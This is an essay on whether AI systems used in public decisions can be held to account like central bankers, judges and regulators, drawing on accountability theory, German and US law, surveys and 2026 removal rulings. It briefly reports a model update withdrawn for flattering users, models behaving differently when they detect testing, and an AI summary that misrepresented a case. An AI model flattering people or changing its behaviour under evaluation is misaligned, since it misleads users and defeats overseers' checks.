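# Whether AI Decision-Makers Can Be Held to Account as Unelected Human Officials Are

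## What unelected officials are expected to offer besides good results

Modern states give considerable power to unelected officials. Central bankers set interest rates, judges send people to prison, and the heads of regulators decide which medicines a pharmacy may sell. Those who hold power because of their expertise, such as central bankers and the heads of regulators, are called technocrats. People usually defend technocrats by arguing that they get better results than politicians would and that they stay under control, because elected bodies appoint them, somebody can remove them, and they have to explain what they did. Governments now use AI systems to advise on public decisions and sometimes to make them, so whether a machine could be under control in the same sense has become a practical question.

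Suppose a central bank governor raises interest rates by half a percentage point because inflation is too high. Mortgage payments go up, some firms stop hiring, and some people lose their jobs. Now suppose an AI system, working from the same data, would have made the same increase on the same day, with the same effects on inflation and jobs. Someone who judges only by results has no reason to prefer the governor. But most people would still want to know who put the system in charge, and where they could complain if the increase turned out to be a mistake.

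The possibility of a mistake matters even to someone who cares only about results. An interest rate rise takes a year or more to work through the economy, so nobody can check whether it was right when it is made. A central bank governor knows that they will have to face a parliamentary committee later if they got it wrong. If two decision-makers get equal results on one occasion, that doesn't show what will happen after a bad result.

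### Accountability and its forum

The governor owes the committee accountability, a word people use for almost any virtue in government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defines it narrowly enough that one can check for it. He describes a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office, a superior or even a journalist.

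Bovens describes the stages of giving an account as information, debate and judgment. A central bank, for example, publishes its forecasts and the minutes of its meetings. A legislative committee then asks the governor why the forecasts were wrong. Finally, the committee approves or condemns the bank's conduct, and the government may decide not to reappoint the governor.

Scholars disagreed over whether an actor who merely reports and answers questions counts as accountable. Bovens thinks the actor is only supplying information unless the forum, the body it answers to, could also sanction it, even if the forum never does. He then softens "sanctions" to "consequences", because an ombudsman often has no power to punish anyone and still gets people redress. Consequences run from fines and criminal penalties to bad publicity. Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner, faced two courts after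 allegations of nepotism, and the publicity also wrecked her public image and career. The forum does not have to impose the consequence itself. An audit office can expose waste and leave it to parliament to press the minister, who then presses the head of the agency.

Some of this wording is hard to apply when the actor is a machine. Bovens allows the actor to be an organisation, so an accountable actor need not have feelings. But organisations contain people with careers to lose, and an AI system does not obviously contain anyone. Bovens also counts a veto as a consequence, and a parliament could overturn an AI system's rate decision as easily as a governor's. Bovens was writing about European officials and had no reason to ask whether a veto that does the actor no harm serves the same purpose as a ruined career.

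The definition clearly excludes some things that people offer in place of accountability, including transparency and consultation. A central bank could publish every line of a rate-setting system's code, but there would be no accountability until a particular body had the job of examining it and the power to act. Consultation doesn't qualify because it gathers views before a decision, whereas an actor accounts for its conduct afterwards.

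### Five features, and reasons

Bovens's definition is mostly about what happens after a decision. People who defend technocrats also point to how officials got the job and what they personally have riding on it. Five features come up again and again:

- Elected bodies appoint them. In many countries a president or government names the central bank governor and the legislature confirms the choice. Authority passes from voters to representatives to the official, and answerability passes back the same way. These links form the chain of delegation.
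- Somebody can remove them, although for independent officials the law often requires serious misconduct first.
- They are personally liable, at least for some things. An official who takes bribes can go to prison.
- They have a shared stake in what they decide. The governor has savings in the same currency as everybody else and will retire in the same economy.
- They take the blame. When a policy fails, the public has somebody to be angry with, and a resignation shows that one person has owned the failure.

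None of these works well unless officials give reasons. A committee that cannot find out why the governor raised rates can judge the decision only by its results, which may have been luck. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) makes the more general point that oversight works only if the overseers can evaluate what they oversee.

Rost scored six arrangements for governing AI or similar technology on several criteria, using Bovens's three stages to test accountability. One arrangement was American courts' use of COMPAS, a commercial statistical tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Rost rated its accountability as strained, because trade secrecy blocks access to information and neither the developer nor the court system has to justify errors before any regular forum. Rost rated accountability as strong under the US Food and Drug Administration's regime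 for medical devices that use AI. Manufacturers must submit evidence before they can sell a device, advisory committees debate in public, and the agency can recall devices. These are one analyst's ratings, as Rost acknowledges, and even the regime rated strong holds the manufacturer to account rather than the device.

### Adviser, decider or officeholder

An AI system could take part in the rate decision in three ways. It could advise, recommending half a point and leaving the governor to decide whether to follow. It could decide under a named official. The new rate would then take effect automatically, and the governor overseeing the system would answer for it. Or it could hold the office itself, with no human decision-maker, as Albania's AI minister does, at least in name. A system that holds the office is an AI officeholder. The broader term, AI decision-maker, covers any system whose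 outputs settle public decisions, whether or not a human formally signs them.

The five features still apply to a human when the system only advises. They apply more loosely when it decides under somebody's name, and to no human official when it holds the office. This might suggest that advice is harmless, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court took roughly that view of COMPAS. As Rost recounts, the court let judges keep seeing the scores, with written warnings about the tool's limits, but did not let a score determine the sentence.

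People tend to rely too heavily on a machine's output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which giving people a score did not make their decisions more accurate. In some conditions it widened the racial gap in those decisions, because participants anchored on the number. In *Fault Lines* (2026), interviewees in the British public sector saw the same tendency in colleagues. One described a social worker who had an AI assistant summarise an assessment, then read the summary and found that its content was completely different from the assessment. If she had been too busy to read it, the client might have ended up with the wrong care plan, and the AI system would in effect have made a decision that she only signed.

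An official who is put in charge of an AI system can also be responsible in name only. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sorts human oversight by how close the person is to the decision. A human "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. In any of these roles, a manager who neither understands the system nor has the power to change it does not secure responsibility, even if the organisation chart lists them as responsible.

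### Real officials as the yardstick

A fair comparison sets AI decision-makers against unelected officials as they actually are, on each feature separately. A machine could easily fall short of an ideal official who explains every decision, resigns over failures and pays for the damage, but real officials fall short of that ideal too. A federal judge in the United States holds office for life, and litigants generally cannot sue the judge over a ruling. A central banker whose rate rises help to cause a recession will quite likely serve out the term.

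Where an AI system cannot have a feature, there may be a functional equivalent, a different arrangement that serves the same purpose. Whether a substitute is adequate depends largely on what the feature was meant to do. A public fund might compensate quite a few people for a recession, while a governor's personal savings would compensate almost nobody, so the fund could be better for compensation. But it would not frighten the decision-maker into taking care.

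### Sætra's case for a technocracy of AI

*A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (Sætra, 2020) makes one of the most direct cases for letting AI systems govern. Sætra uses "technocracy" in a fairly limited sense. Citizens and politicians choose society's goals, and experts in science and technology hold power over policy and work out how to achieve those goals.

Sætra imagines a "magical decision box" of unknown origin that takes in goals and constraints and returns policies, and asks whether a society should use it. Rigorous tests show that the box beats human experts by a wide margin, and nobody has found a major error. But nobody can work out how it reasons, even in retrospect.

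The argument for giving AI the power to make policy has three premises. First, a society should judge policies by its own fundamental values, and finding those values is the first purpose of politics. Second, it should implement the policies that best serve those values. Third, AI is better than humans at finding and enacting such policies in certain areas, such as complex macroeconomic questions. It follows that AI should have the power to do so in those areas. Sætra calls this defence shallow because it holds only if it can answer five objections, and the replies vary in quality.

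Two objections to government by AI are that people need to take part in politics to flourish, and that they will not see a government as legitimate if they have no part in it. Sætra answers that people would still debate and set the goals, and that politics about basic values might be easier to join than politics is now. Another objection is that computers should not make decisions that affect human wellbeing. Sætra replies that, taken literally, this would rule out even brake assistance in cars. To the objection that AI is opaque, Sætra responds that politicians already depend on experts whose reasoning they cannot follow, and can judge those experts by their results.

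The remaining objection is that nobody would clearly be responsible, and Sætra concedes much of it. Politicians now answer for their bureaucracies, but Sætra says this would stop working with AI technocrats, because nobody would assume that politicians controlled them as they now control bureaucrats. As replacements, Sætra proposes making the systems' producers legally responsible or setting up a human council to direct and supervise the AI. Sætra also wants backup systems, so that people can step in when the AI fails or scale it back if they change their minds.

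The third premise is a stipulation, and Sætra said in 2020 that no existing AI could support a full technocracy. The stipulation helps in thinking about accountability because it holds results fixed, as the two identical rate rises do, so any objection that survives must be about something else. The objection about responsibility seems to survive. A council that cannot follow the AI's reasoning can judge it only by outcomes, which in monetary policy arrive late and are hard to separate from the effects of other causes. The AI's producers have profit goals, as Sætra notes, and no elected body appointed them. So the proposal moves the features of accountability from the decision-maker to the people around it, and leaves open how many of those features would still work.

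Sætra falls back on a comparison with present practice, having claimed only that rule by AI might be better than what people have now, not that it would be ideal. The philosopher John Danaher, a critic of rule by algorithm, had already objected that a fault in today's government is no reason to accept a more serious version of the same fault. Danaher is right, but someone still has to show that the fault would be more serious under AI. According to the University of Oslo, Sætra's later position is that people who think human involvement in politics really matters may also need to find new and stronger defences of it.

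### The case for a human at the end of the line

In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue for a "non-delegable core", a set of public decisions for which a human must remain answerable however capable AI systems become. They argue that accountability is part of what governing is, and they leave open the question of what AI agents can do. If they are right, even a magical decision box that produced better results would not remove the need for a human to answer for these decisions.

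They do not oppose using AI, and they think a state also fails people when it declines to use a system that would materially help them. They reject token supervision, disputing that the formal presence of a human is enough. Their position leaves plenty of room for AI to advise officials and perhaps some for it to make decisions under a named official who has real control, but none for an AI officeholder with power over the core decisions. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It holds that AI can support the work of officials, and that the bureaucracy keeps its democratic legitimacy so long as every human moral agent in it answers to elected officials.

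The disagreement with Sætra is about what accountability is for. If its purpose is to make officials behave well, another tool might achieve that, and a well-tested machine under a competent council could be acceptable. If accountability is part of what gives anyone the right to rule, nothing can replace it unless a human is ultimately answerable. Engin and colleagues take the latter view and cite Bovens for it. But under Bovens's definition, the actor only has to explain itself and may face consequences. Concluding that a human must answer requires a further premise, that only a human can really do those things. That premise might well be true, and one can examine it feature by feature.

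### What people say they would accept

Survey researchers have tried to find out whether the public cares about any of this once results are good. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020), by Starke and Lünich, was an early attempt. This online experiment with 572 people compared decisions by EU politicians alone, by AI systems alone, and by the two together. Respondents thought the existing arrangement, with politicians alone, was the most democratic, but they rated the mixed arrangement equally on the decision process and the quality of outcomes. AI on its own did badly, and *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of such studies, reports that people consistently saw it as illegitimate. The experiment is old by AI standards, and it varied who decides without separating good results from accountability.

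Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, came closer to separating them. They showed 1,198 people in the United Kingdom short descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare claims and bail. Some descriptions had humans doing the work, while others had AI doing routine parts of it and spelled out the benefits. The rest described the same use of AI and its benefits but also warned either that the state would come to depend on the system, that people could not properly challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

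When people read only about the benefits of AI, average trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71. Their sense of losing control over important decisions also rose, by 0.36 points from an average of 4.14 under human administration, on a scale from 1 to 7. The warnings had a much bigger effect, even though people who read them also read about the benefits. The sense of lost control rose to 5.36 among people who read that they could not properly challenge decisions, and to 5.43 with either of the other warnings. Trust fell below its level under human administration, and about two thirds or more of each warned group wanted less AI in government.

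None of the descriptions warned people about human officials who are opaque or hard to challenge, though such officials exist. The experiment therefore shows that people dislike power they cannot contest, but not that they dislike it more when a machine holds it.

*Holding AI Accountable Like Herding Cats* (2026) is the most relevant study to the two identical rate rises. It used three survey experiments with 1,135 people in China to test how an AI system's accountability and effectiveness each affect whether people see it as legitimate. Accountability mattered most when a decision left the citizen worse off, while effectiveness counted for more when the citizen gained. A rate rise costs borrowers money immediately and helps everyone else slowly. If the Chinese result carries over to central banking, which is uncertain, borrowers would be the ones asking who is accountable for the AI's decisions.

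Other surveys suggest that the public is keener on AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which draws on more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, found that 58% trust AI chatbots more than they trust their elected representatives. But people can trust a chatbot without wanting it to govern. In the same project's data, as reported in *How the World Lives with AI*, only 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. The project's review of its year, *Democracy and AI*, reports that 28% would have an AI system override established rules or authorities when it calculates a better outcome. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found a similar gap in *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026). More than four in ten people thought AI could help governments improve services or cut costs,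 but fewer trusted governments to provide safeguards such as effective human oversight.

All of this is evidence about attitudes, which can change. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv gave more than 1,500 workers either a human or an algorithmic manager. Weeks later, the experience had barely changed the workers' views on AI in government decisions, while factual information about the technology could shift opinion significantly. The public might accept a rate-setting AI in spring and reject it in autumn after reading more about it, but the system's right to set rates would not have changed. People have tolerated many rulers who had no right to rule, and have resented courts for correct judgments. A borrower who loses a house to a mistaken rate rise has a grievance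 and needs somewhere to take it, regardless of how many people say they trust the system.

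## Tracing the appointment back to voters

Unelected officials hold office through a chain of delegation from voters, not through trust. Checking whether that chain reaches an AI decision-maker means listing every link between voters and the decision, and recording who filled each link, under what mandate, and who can change it today.

For a central bank governor, the chain of appointment is short, running from voters through parliament and the government that appoints the governor to the committee that votes on the interest rate. Parliament can amend the act under which they all work. A chain has a gap wherever nobody can be named for a link, or whoever filled the link had no public mandate to do so.

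### The chain in political science and German law

Strøm's *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (2000) describes parliamentary government as a series of delegations. A later book with the same title traces them in 17 West European countries through four stages: from voters to members of parliament, from parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, within the cabinet, and from ministers to civil servants.

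Delegation can go wrong because the people delegating cannot see what a candidate is like (adverse selection) or cannot watch what the candidate does once appointed (moral hazard). Strøm thinks parliamentary systems may be well suited to dealing with adverse selection but are less certain to prevent moral hazard. Political parties help with selection because they usually know their candidates for years before making them ministers. A government that wants to use an AI model has no such experience with it. The private company that trained the model did most of the screening.

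In Germany, the chain is a matter of constitutional law. The country's constitution, the Basic Law, provides that all state authority comes from the people. Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, a legal scholar and Federal Constitutional Court judge, developed this principle into a theory of democratic legitimation. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, summarises the theory as an uninterrupted chain of legitimation from the people to the public body for every act of the state. A post on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law forum, explains that the aim was control by the people as a whole, so students could not claim to run a public university democratically just because they were a majority there.

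The legal scholar Becker, in *The Principle of Democracy*, divides the chain into two strands. In the personal strand, someone closer to parliament appoints each official, up to a minister who answers to parliament directly. The other strand is the statute that grants and limits the official's power. Strength in one strand can make up for weakness in the other, so an official many steps away from parliament may still have enough authority if a detailed statute leaves little discretion. But neither strand can completely replace the other.

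An AI officeholder has no place in the personal strand unless a legislature creates one. German lawmakers have dealt with a milder version of this problem. Since 2017, § 35a of the Administrative Procedures Act has allowed agencies to issue fully automated decisions if a legal provision permits automation for that type of case and the agency has no discretion or margin of judgment (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, *Germany*, 2026). Only the legislature may choose which procedures are suitable. Few have qualified so far, among them broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration. If an agency automates a decision that called for discretion, the decision is unlawful and may be void.

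So the statute can stand in for the missing official when it leaves nothing to decide. But laws for particular sectors can depart from this restriction. The parallel rule for social benefits permits full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. Bavaria's 2022 law does not ban automating discretion, and relies on regular checks of the algorithms and on legal safeguards. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer add that public authorities still mainly use deterministic programs, which follow fixed rules that a court can retrace. A language model that assesses a patient from a medical report does not work this way.

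The Constitutional Court has relaxed the doctrine in places. In 2002 it allowed employees' representatives to sit on the boards of two public water associations, although nobody in the chain of legitimation had appointed them. They held only a third of the seats, and other bodies supervised the boards. The court accepted, among other things, that their presence might make the associations work better, and that carrying out a statute more efficiently helps put parliament's will into effect. Becker objected that the associations could have learned what their workers knew without giving them votes. Supporters of AI could borrow the court's argument for a system that applies the law more faithfully than tired clerks do, but the court used it only to justify a minority role.

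Independent banking supervisors raised a similar difficulty. The Federal Constitutional Court's *If interpreted strictly, the framework for the European Banking Union* (2019), a press release on the judgment, explains that their independence lowers democratic legitimation and therefore needs a justification. The court accepted the lower legitimation because other safeguards compensated for it, including how supervisors are appointed, their duty to report to parliaments, and judicial review. For the European bodies, it also wanted a guarantee that the member states and EU institutions could amend or revoke the legal basis. German law therefore tolerates a weak link between voters and supervisors if elected bodies can still change the arrangement.

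### Whether an AI could be an officer in American law

Under the US Constitution's Appointments Clause, the president appoints the principal officers of the federal government with the Senate's consent. Congress may let the president alone, the courts or the heads of departments appoint "inferior" officers.

In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court held that an in-house judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, was an officer and had not been properly appointed. Commission staff, not the commissioners themselves, had picked the judge. He had fined Raymond Lucia $300,000 and barred him from the investment industry for life over his marketing of a retirement strategy. The Court considered the judge an officer because he held a continuing position established by law and had significant authority, such as taking testimony and ruling on evidence. Lucia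 was entitled to a new hearing before a different, properly appointed judge.

Before *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), patent judges appointed by the Secretary of Commerce could cancel a patent, and no Senate-confirmed official could review their ruling. The Supreme Court held that inferior officers could not have that much power, so it allowed the director of the Patent Office, a presidential appointee, to review their decisions.

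An AI system that ran hearings as Lucia's judge did would exercise significant authority, but it probably could not be an officer. Under the Constitution, officers swear an oath and Congress can impeach them, and the federal civil service statute defines an officer as an individual. These provisions seem to be written for human beings, though the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. If an AI system cannot be an officer, it cannot lawfully hold an officer's power, and the government would have to treat it as a tool used by a properly appointed person.

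*Arthrex* gave the director the power to review decisions but no duty to review any particular one. An agency could easily arrange the same on paper by placing an AI system under a Senate-confirmed head, even if the system issued 50,000 rulings a year and the head read only a dozen. The remedy in *Lucia* would be harder to reproduce. The Court required a different judge because the first had already made up his mind, and a second copy of the same model would not provide a fresh hearing.

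### How much an elected body may hand over

A perfectly valid appointment can still hand over too much. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a legislature may delegate to an agency that is independent of day-to-day politics:

- The legislature can specify the goal, and the public's preferences about it are fairly settled.
- Politicians would struggle to stick to the goal themselves, for example because they would be tempted to cut interest rates before an election.
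- There is good reason to expect the agency's instruments to work.
- The agency will not have to make big choices about society's values or about who gains and who loses.
- The legislature is able to oversee the agency.

The political theorist van ’t Klooster (2025), in *Central Banks*, describes this as the view that elected politicians make the major distributional choices when they delegate and leave technical questions to experts, but argues that real central banks do not work that way. The legislature writes a mandate, usually in very general terms. The central bank turns this into a measurable objective, works out a strategy, sets the interest rate and trades in the markets to bring that rate about. The government may have a modest say in the objective, but the bank makes the decisions after that.

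The European Central Bank has a legal duty to maintain price stability. According to van 't Klooster's *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy*, the bank decided in 1998 that this meant inflation below 2%, then changed the definition in 2003 to below but close to 2%, announcing both decisions in press releases. Weighing jobs against prices is a political choice even when experts make it, as the Bank of England did after the Brexit vote. It expected inflation to exceed its target and chose to tolerate this, arguing that preventing it would raise unemployment by 250,000.

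Van ’t Klooster rejects the view, which the economist Paul Samuelson put to the US Congress in 1964, that elected governments must always be able to reverse the political choices they delegate. Applied strictly, that principle would also rule out independent competition authorities and environmental commissions. He argues that governments may delegate such choices if they can show citizens that better policy makes up for the loss of control. He thinks this justification no longer works for the European Central Bank as it stands, because the bank now buys, for example, the bonds of individual oil companies and airlines, and central bankers have no special competence in deciding which firms to support.

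Leah Downey, another political theorist, thinks elected bodies need to keep the power to direct policy. A legislature can't foresee everything when it writes a mandate, so if it afterwards only checks for compliance, it has given away decisions that it ought to control. Downey wants legislators to review monetary policy regularly and redirect it when they disagree, with experts using their discretion in between. Better explanations from the central bank would not be enough, because explanations alone don't give people the means to change what the bank does.

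### What a vote for an AI system may leave out

A legislature could easily pass an act that names an AI system and gives it a job. Albania used a decree for its AI minister, Diella. Austria has drafted a law that would expressly permit AI in public administration. *KI in der Verwaltung* (Kneidinger and Lohninger, 2026), a comment for the digital rights group epicenter.works, welcomes the idea of a legal framework and points out that the administration already uses such systems, so express permission would come after the fact.

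Such a vote settles which system does the job, but it may not settle what counts as a good reason in that system's decisions. Developers shape that in training, when they choose the data, write rules for the model's behaviour and reward some answers over others. OpenAI publishes its rules in the *Model Spec*, which ranks instructions by who gives them. The company's top-level rules override the instructions of customers who build on the model, as a ministry would. The ministry did not choose these rules, and voters cannot trace them back to anyone they elected, although many of the rules are sensible and the ministry might well have chosen the same ones.

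Vague goals leave more room for the developer's values. If an act requires a system to allocate public housing fairly, the model has to supply a meaning for "fairly", much as the European Central Bank supplied a number for price stability. The bank published its number, but a model may apply a definition of fairness that nobody, including its developer, has written down.

The developer may also change the model after the vote. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, without changing its name, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model far too flattering. If a government had given that model a public post, the holder of the post would in effect have changed twice in about a week, without anyone in government deciding to change it.

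Many updates to an AI system are trivial, and human officials also change their minds. By the end of their careers, some American justices held views far from those of the president who chose them, and the Senate never held a second confirmation hearing. An update differs from a change of mind because someone outside the chain of delegation decides on it, and it can alter every later decision.

A sensible rule would be to judge an update by its effect on decisions. Before the update takes effect, the agency would run the new version on a fixed set of past cases, several times each, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. If more than an agreed share of the decisions changed, whoever approved the original system would have to approve the new one. The comparison should always be with the last version they approved. Otherwise ten small updates, each within the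 limit, could add up to a very different system that nobody had approved.

### A benefits agency with a commercial model

Suppose a country pays a disability allowance to anyone who "cannot reasonably be expected to work full time". Its benefits agency licenses a commercial language model to read medical reports and decide claims. Parliament has passed a rule, like the German one for social benefits, that allows full automation in suitable cases.

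| Link | Who filled it | Mandate | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | Voters | A general election | Voters, at the next election |
| Minister | Prime minister, with parliament's support | To run the welfare ministry | Prime minister or parliament |
| Benefits act | Parliament | Its power to make law | Parliament |
| Head of the agency | Minister | To carry out the act | Minister |
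| Licence for the model | Agency's purchasing staff | To buy a system that meets a specification | Agency, within the contract |
| Trained model and its updates | Company | None from the public | Company |
| Instructions to the model | Agency staff | To apply the act | Agency staff |
| Decision on a claim | Model | The act and instructions, as the model interprets them | Appeals tribunal, one claim at a time |

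The chain of authority from voters is unbroken up to the licence for the model. A minister appointed the head of the purchasing staff, and the staff can produce the specification they used. But the model already tended to read "reasonably" either strictly or generously when they bought it, and nobody with public authority chose which, so the chain does not extend to that tendency.

Agency staff can restore some of the link to voters by instructing the model how to interpret a word in the act. Forty pages of guidance with worked examples would leave the model little of the word's meaning to decide, while instructions that only repeat the act would leave it nearly all of it.

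Suppose the agency decides 100,000 claims a year, of which 10,000 are borderline, and the model rejects half of those. If an update makes the model slightly stricter, so that it rejects 55%, 500 more people a year will go without the allowance. A minister who wanted to save that money would have to issue new guidance and defend it in parliament. The company's engineers could cause the same change by accident while improving the model's answers in chemistry, and both they and the minister might not notice. The tribunal would see only the cases of claimants who appealed.

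Having a caseworker sign each decision may not help much. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer describe a European Court of Justice case about Schufa, a German company that sells credit scores. The court treated the score itself as an automated decision where it largely determined whether a bank refused credit, even though the bank formally made the decision. A caseworker who signs whatever the model recommends is in much the same position as the bank. The German doctrine of legitimation also supports this conclusion, since Becker notes that the chain of legitimation must cover internal acts that prepare a binding decision as well.

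The agency could close most of the gap. The minister could sign detailed guidance on what "reasonably" means, and staff could test the model against it. The contract could forbid updates without the agency's consent. Or the agency could run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on its own computers, so that no outside company could alter it. The model's values would still come from its original training, and it would gradually fall behind newer models. But parliament could change the guidance whenever it liked, whereas an independent central banker can ignore parliament's advice for years. By Downey's standard, this arrangement might be better than the one most countries use to set interest rates.

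### Human appointees and the values nobody voted for

Defenders of AI can reply that human appointees also bring values nobody voted for, and they are largely right. No voter decided how a caseworker should read "reasonably". Central bankers worked out for themselves what price stability meant, and van 't Klooster notes that governments often appoint them on the central bank's own recommendation. If bringing such values broke the link between officials and voters, hardly any official would have authority.

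Someone in the chain of appointment usually examines a senior official's values before the official takes office. Presidents choose judges partly for their outlook, and senators question the nominees about it and can reject them. Governments tend to buy software on price, speed and accuracy, but they could examine a model's values too, and far more thoroughly than a nominee's. The ministry could run 10,000 invented claims through the model before signing the contract, and publish the results. Models sometimes behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, as nominees also do at confirmation hearings.

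Scale is a more serious difference. Five hundred caseworkers will interpret "reasonably" in somewhat different ways, and their strict and generous decisions partly offset each other. This is unfair to claimants who get a strict caseworker, and a single model would probably treat people more alike. But it would also turn one company's training choices into national disability policy, which is the kind of choice Tucker wanted legislatures to keep. If the ministry has tested the model's interpretation of the act, adopted it openly and kept control of updates, the defenders' reply succeeds, and the model's values are no more of a problem than a caseworker's. The reply fails if the company can change that interpretation whenever it likes, because no company has that power over how a caseworker interprets the act.

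## Testing whether removal would work

Even a minister who controls a model's guidance and updates may one day want to remove it. Dismissal is the last resort with human officials. An AI system looks much easier to dismiss, since it has no fixed term or lawyer and a technician could turn it off in an afternoon, but people expect removal to do more than vacate a post. They also deliberately make some officials hard to remove, and this is contentious, as two American court rulings from the summer of 2026 show.

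### Two rulings on the same day

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court decided two cases about whether a president may fire people who run government agencies, and the president won only one of them. Chief Justice Roberts wrote both majority opinions.

The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) concerned the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. Congress had allowed presidents to remove the agency's five commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

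The Court held by six votes to three that he could do this. The commission writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies in federal court. The majority counted these as executive powers, which the Constitution gives to the president. It reasoned that those who exercise them must be removable at will, because only then are they accountable to the president, and the president to the people. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had protected the commissioners for 90 years. The majority also doubted that such protection makes officials independent, since an agency that escapes the president's control often becomes more subservient to Congress.

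Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that Congress and presidents had long agreed to keep some decisions away from party politics. She also pointed out that other safeguards stop working once a president can fire people at will. No more than three of the trade commissioners may belong to the same party, but a president can get around that by firing everyone from the other party. The commission was down to two members when she wrote. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Trump had dismissed dozens of officials with similar protection since January 2025, and the president can probably now fire the members of dozens of agencies at will.

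The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, fared better. Its governors serve 14-year terms, and a president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump tried to fire one of them, Lisa Cook, over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the bank. No president had fired a governor in the bank's 111-year history. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the governors' protection by five votes to four and let Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continues.

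The majority decided the case on procedure. Before losing her post, Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding. An exchange of papers would have been enough, but a social media post telling her to resign was not. The Court did not fully define "cause". It rejected the government's view that any concern about a governor's conduct or competence was enough, and Cook's view that only misconduct in office or ineligibility for office counted. It set a "substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it bears on the governor's duties. With a lower threshold, any past misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, and governors would have that in mind when they voted.

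The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently mostly on historical grounds, since the country's early national banks were also outside the president's control. Justice Barrett, in a dissent summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. The underlying ideas are also in tension, because in one case the majority treated easy removal as what keeps officials accountable, and in the other as a corrupting influence on their judgment.

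The Cook ruling left Trump free to try again to fire her, and he did. Tucker and Wiseman (2026), in *Trump tries again to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook*, describe a White House letter that gave Cook until 26 August to contest the allegation that she named homes in both Michigan and Georgia as her primary residence, which can get a borrower better terms. Cook denies fraud. Her lawyer says the entry about the Georgia flat was isolated, and that an earlier application to the same lender had called it a holiday home.

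In October the White House set up a three-person committee to recommend whether there is cause to fire Cook. According to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026), its members are Trump's chief economic adviser, his choice for labour secretary and the head of another agency, also his appointee. Cook has refused to appear, and her lawyer called the panel a façade for a decision already made. EconoTimes' *Cook’s Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the hearing has moved from early November to 14 December. More than a year after Trump first tried to fire her, the courts have still not settled whether he has cause.

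### How often officials lose their posts

Judges are about as hard to remove as Federal Reserve governors. Between 1789 and 2025, the US House of Representatives impeached 15 federal judges, and the Senate convicted and removed eight of them. Others resigned before Congress could act, so the count understates how many lost their posts over misconduct. Britain's Parliament has used its power to remove senior judges only once, in 1830, against Sir Jonah Barrington, an Irish judge who had taken money paid into his court.

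Central bank governors elsewhere have had less security. The economist Alex Cukierman and colleagues found that Argentina changed governors nearly once a year between 1950 and 1989, although their count includes governors who left voluntarily. In Turkey, President Erdoğan dismissed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021. The European Union protects its governors through the courts. Latvia suspended its governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, during a bribery investigation, and in 2019 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the suspension because Latvia had not produced enough evidence of serious misconduct.

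A low number of dismissals is hard to interpret. It could mean that officials all behave because they fear dismissal, or that they misbehave and know nobody will act. To tell which is happening, one has to ask how much the threat of removal matters to the official.

### What a dismissal does

Dismissing an official ends their power and opens the post to somebody better. Fear of dismissal may also have kept the official honest beforehand. Because one dismissal can do all of this, people tend to speak of removal as if it had a single purpose. Removing an AI system can have some of these effects without the others.

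Removal works best on an AI system as a way of ending its power. Cook has kept her post through more than a year of litigation, while an agency could withdraw a model the day it decided to. The agency could also repair more of the damage. When a judge is removed for taking bribes, someone has to reopen the old cases one at a time, and there may be nobody to hear them. A benefits agency that found a fault in its model could run every claim from the past year through a corrected version over a weekend, then have staff review those with different results.

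The other two effects correspond to sanction and selection. A sanction gives a person a reason to behave well, whatever they are like, while selection means finding someone who would behave well anyway. In 1999, the political scientist James Fearon drew this distinction for elections and suggested that voters mostly use them to pick good people rather than to punish bad ones.

### Deterring a system that has nothing to lose

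Suppose an official could gain an amount b by misusing a post. Let V be what keeping the post is worth to the official, and p the chance that somebody catches the misuse and removes them. Misuse brings in b and costs p × V on average, so an official who thinks only of their own advantage behaves if:

p × V > b

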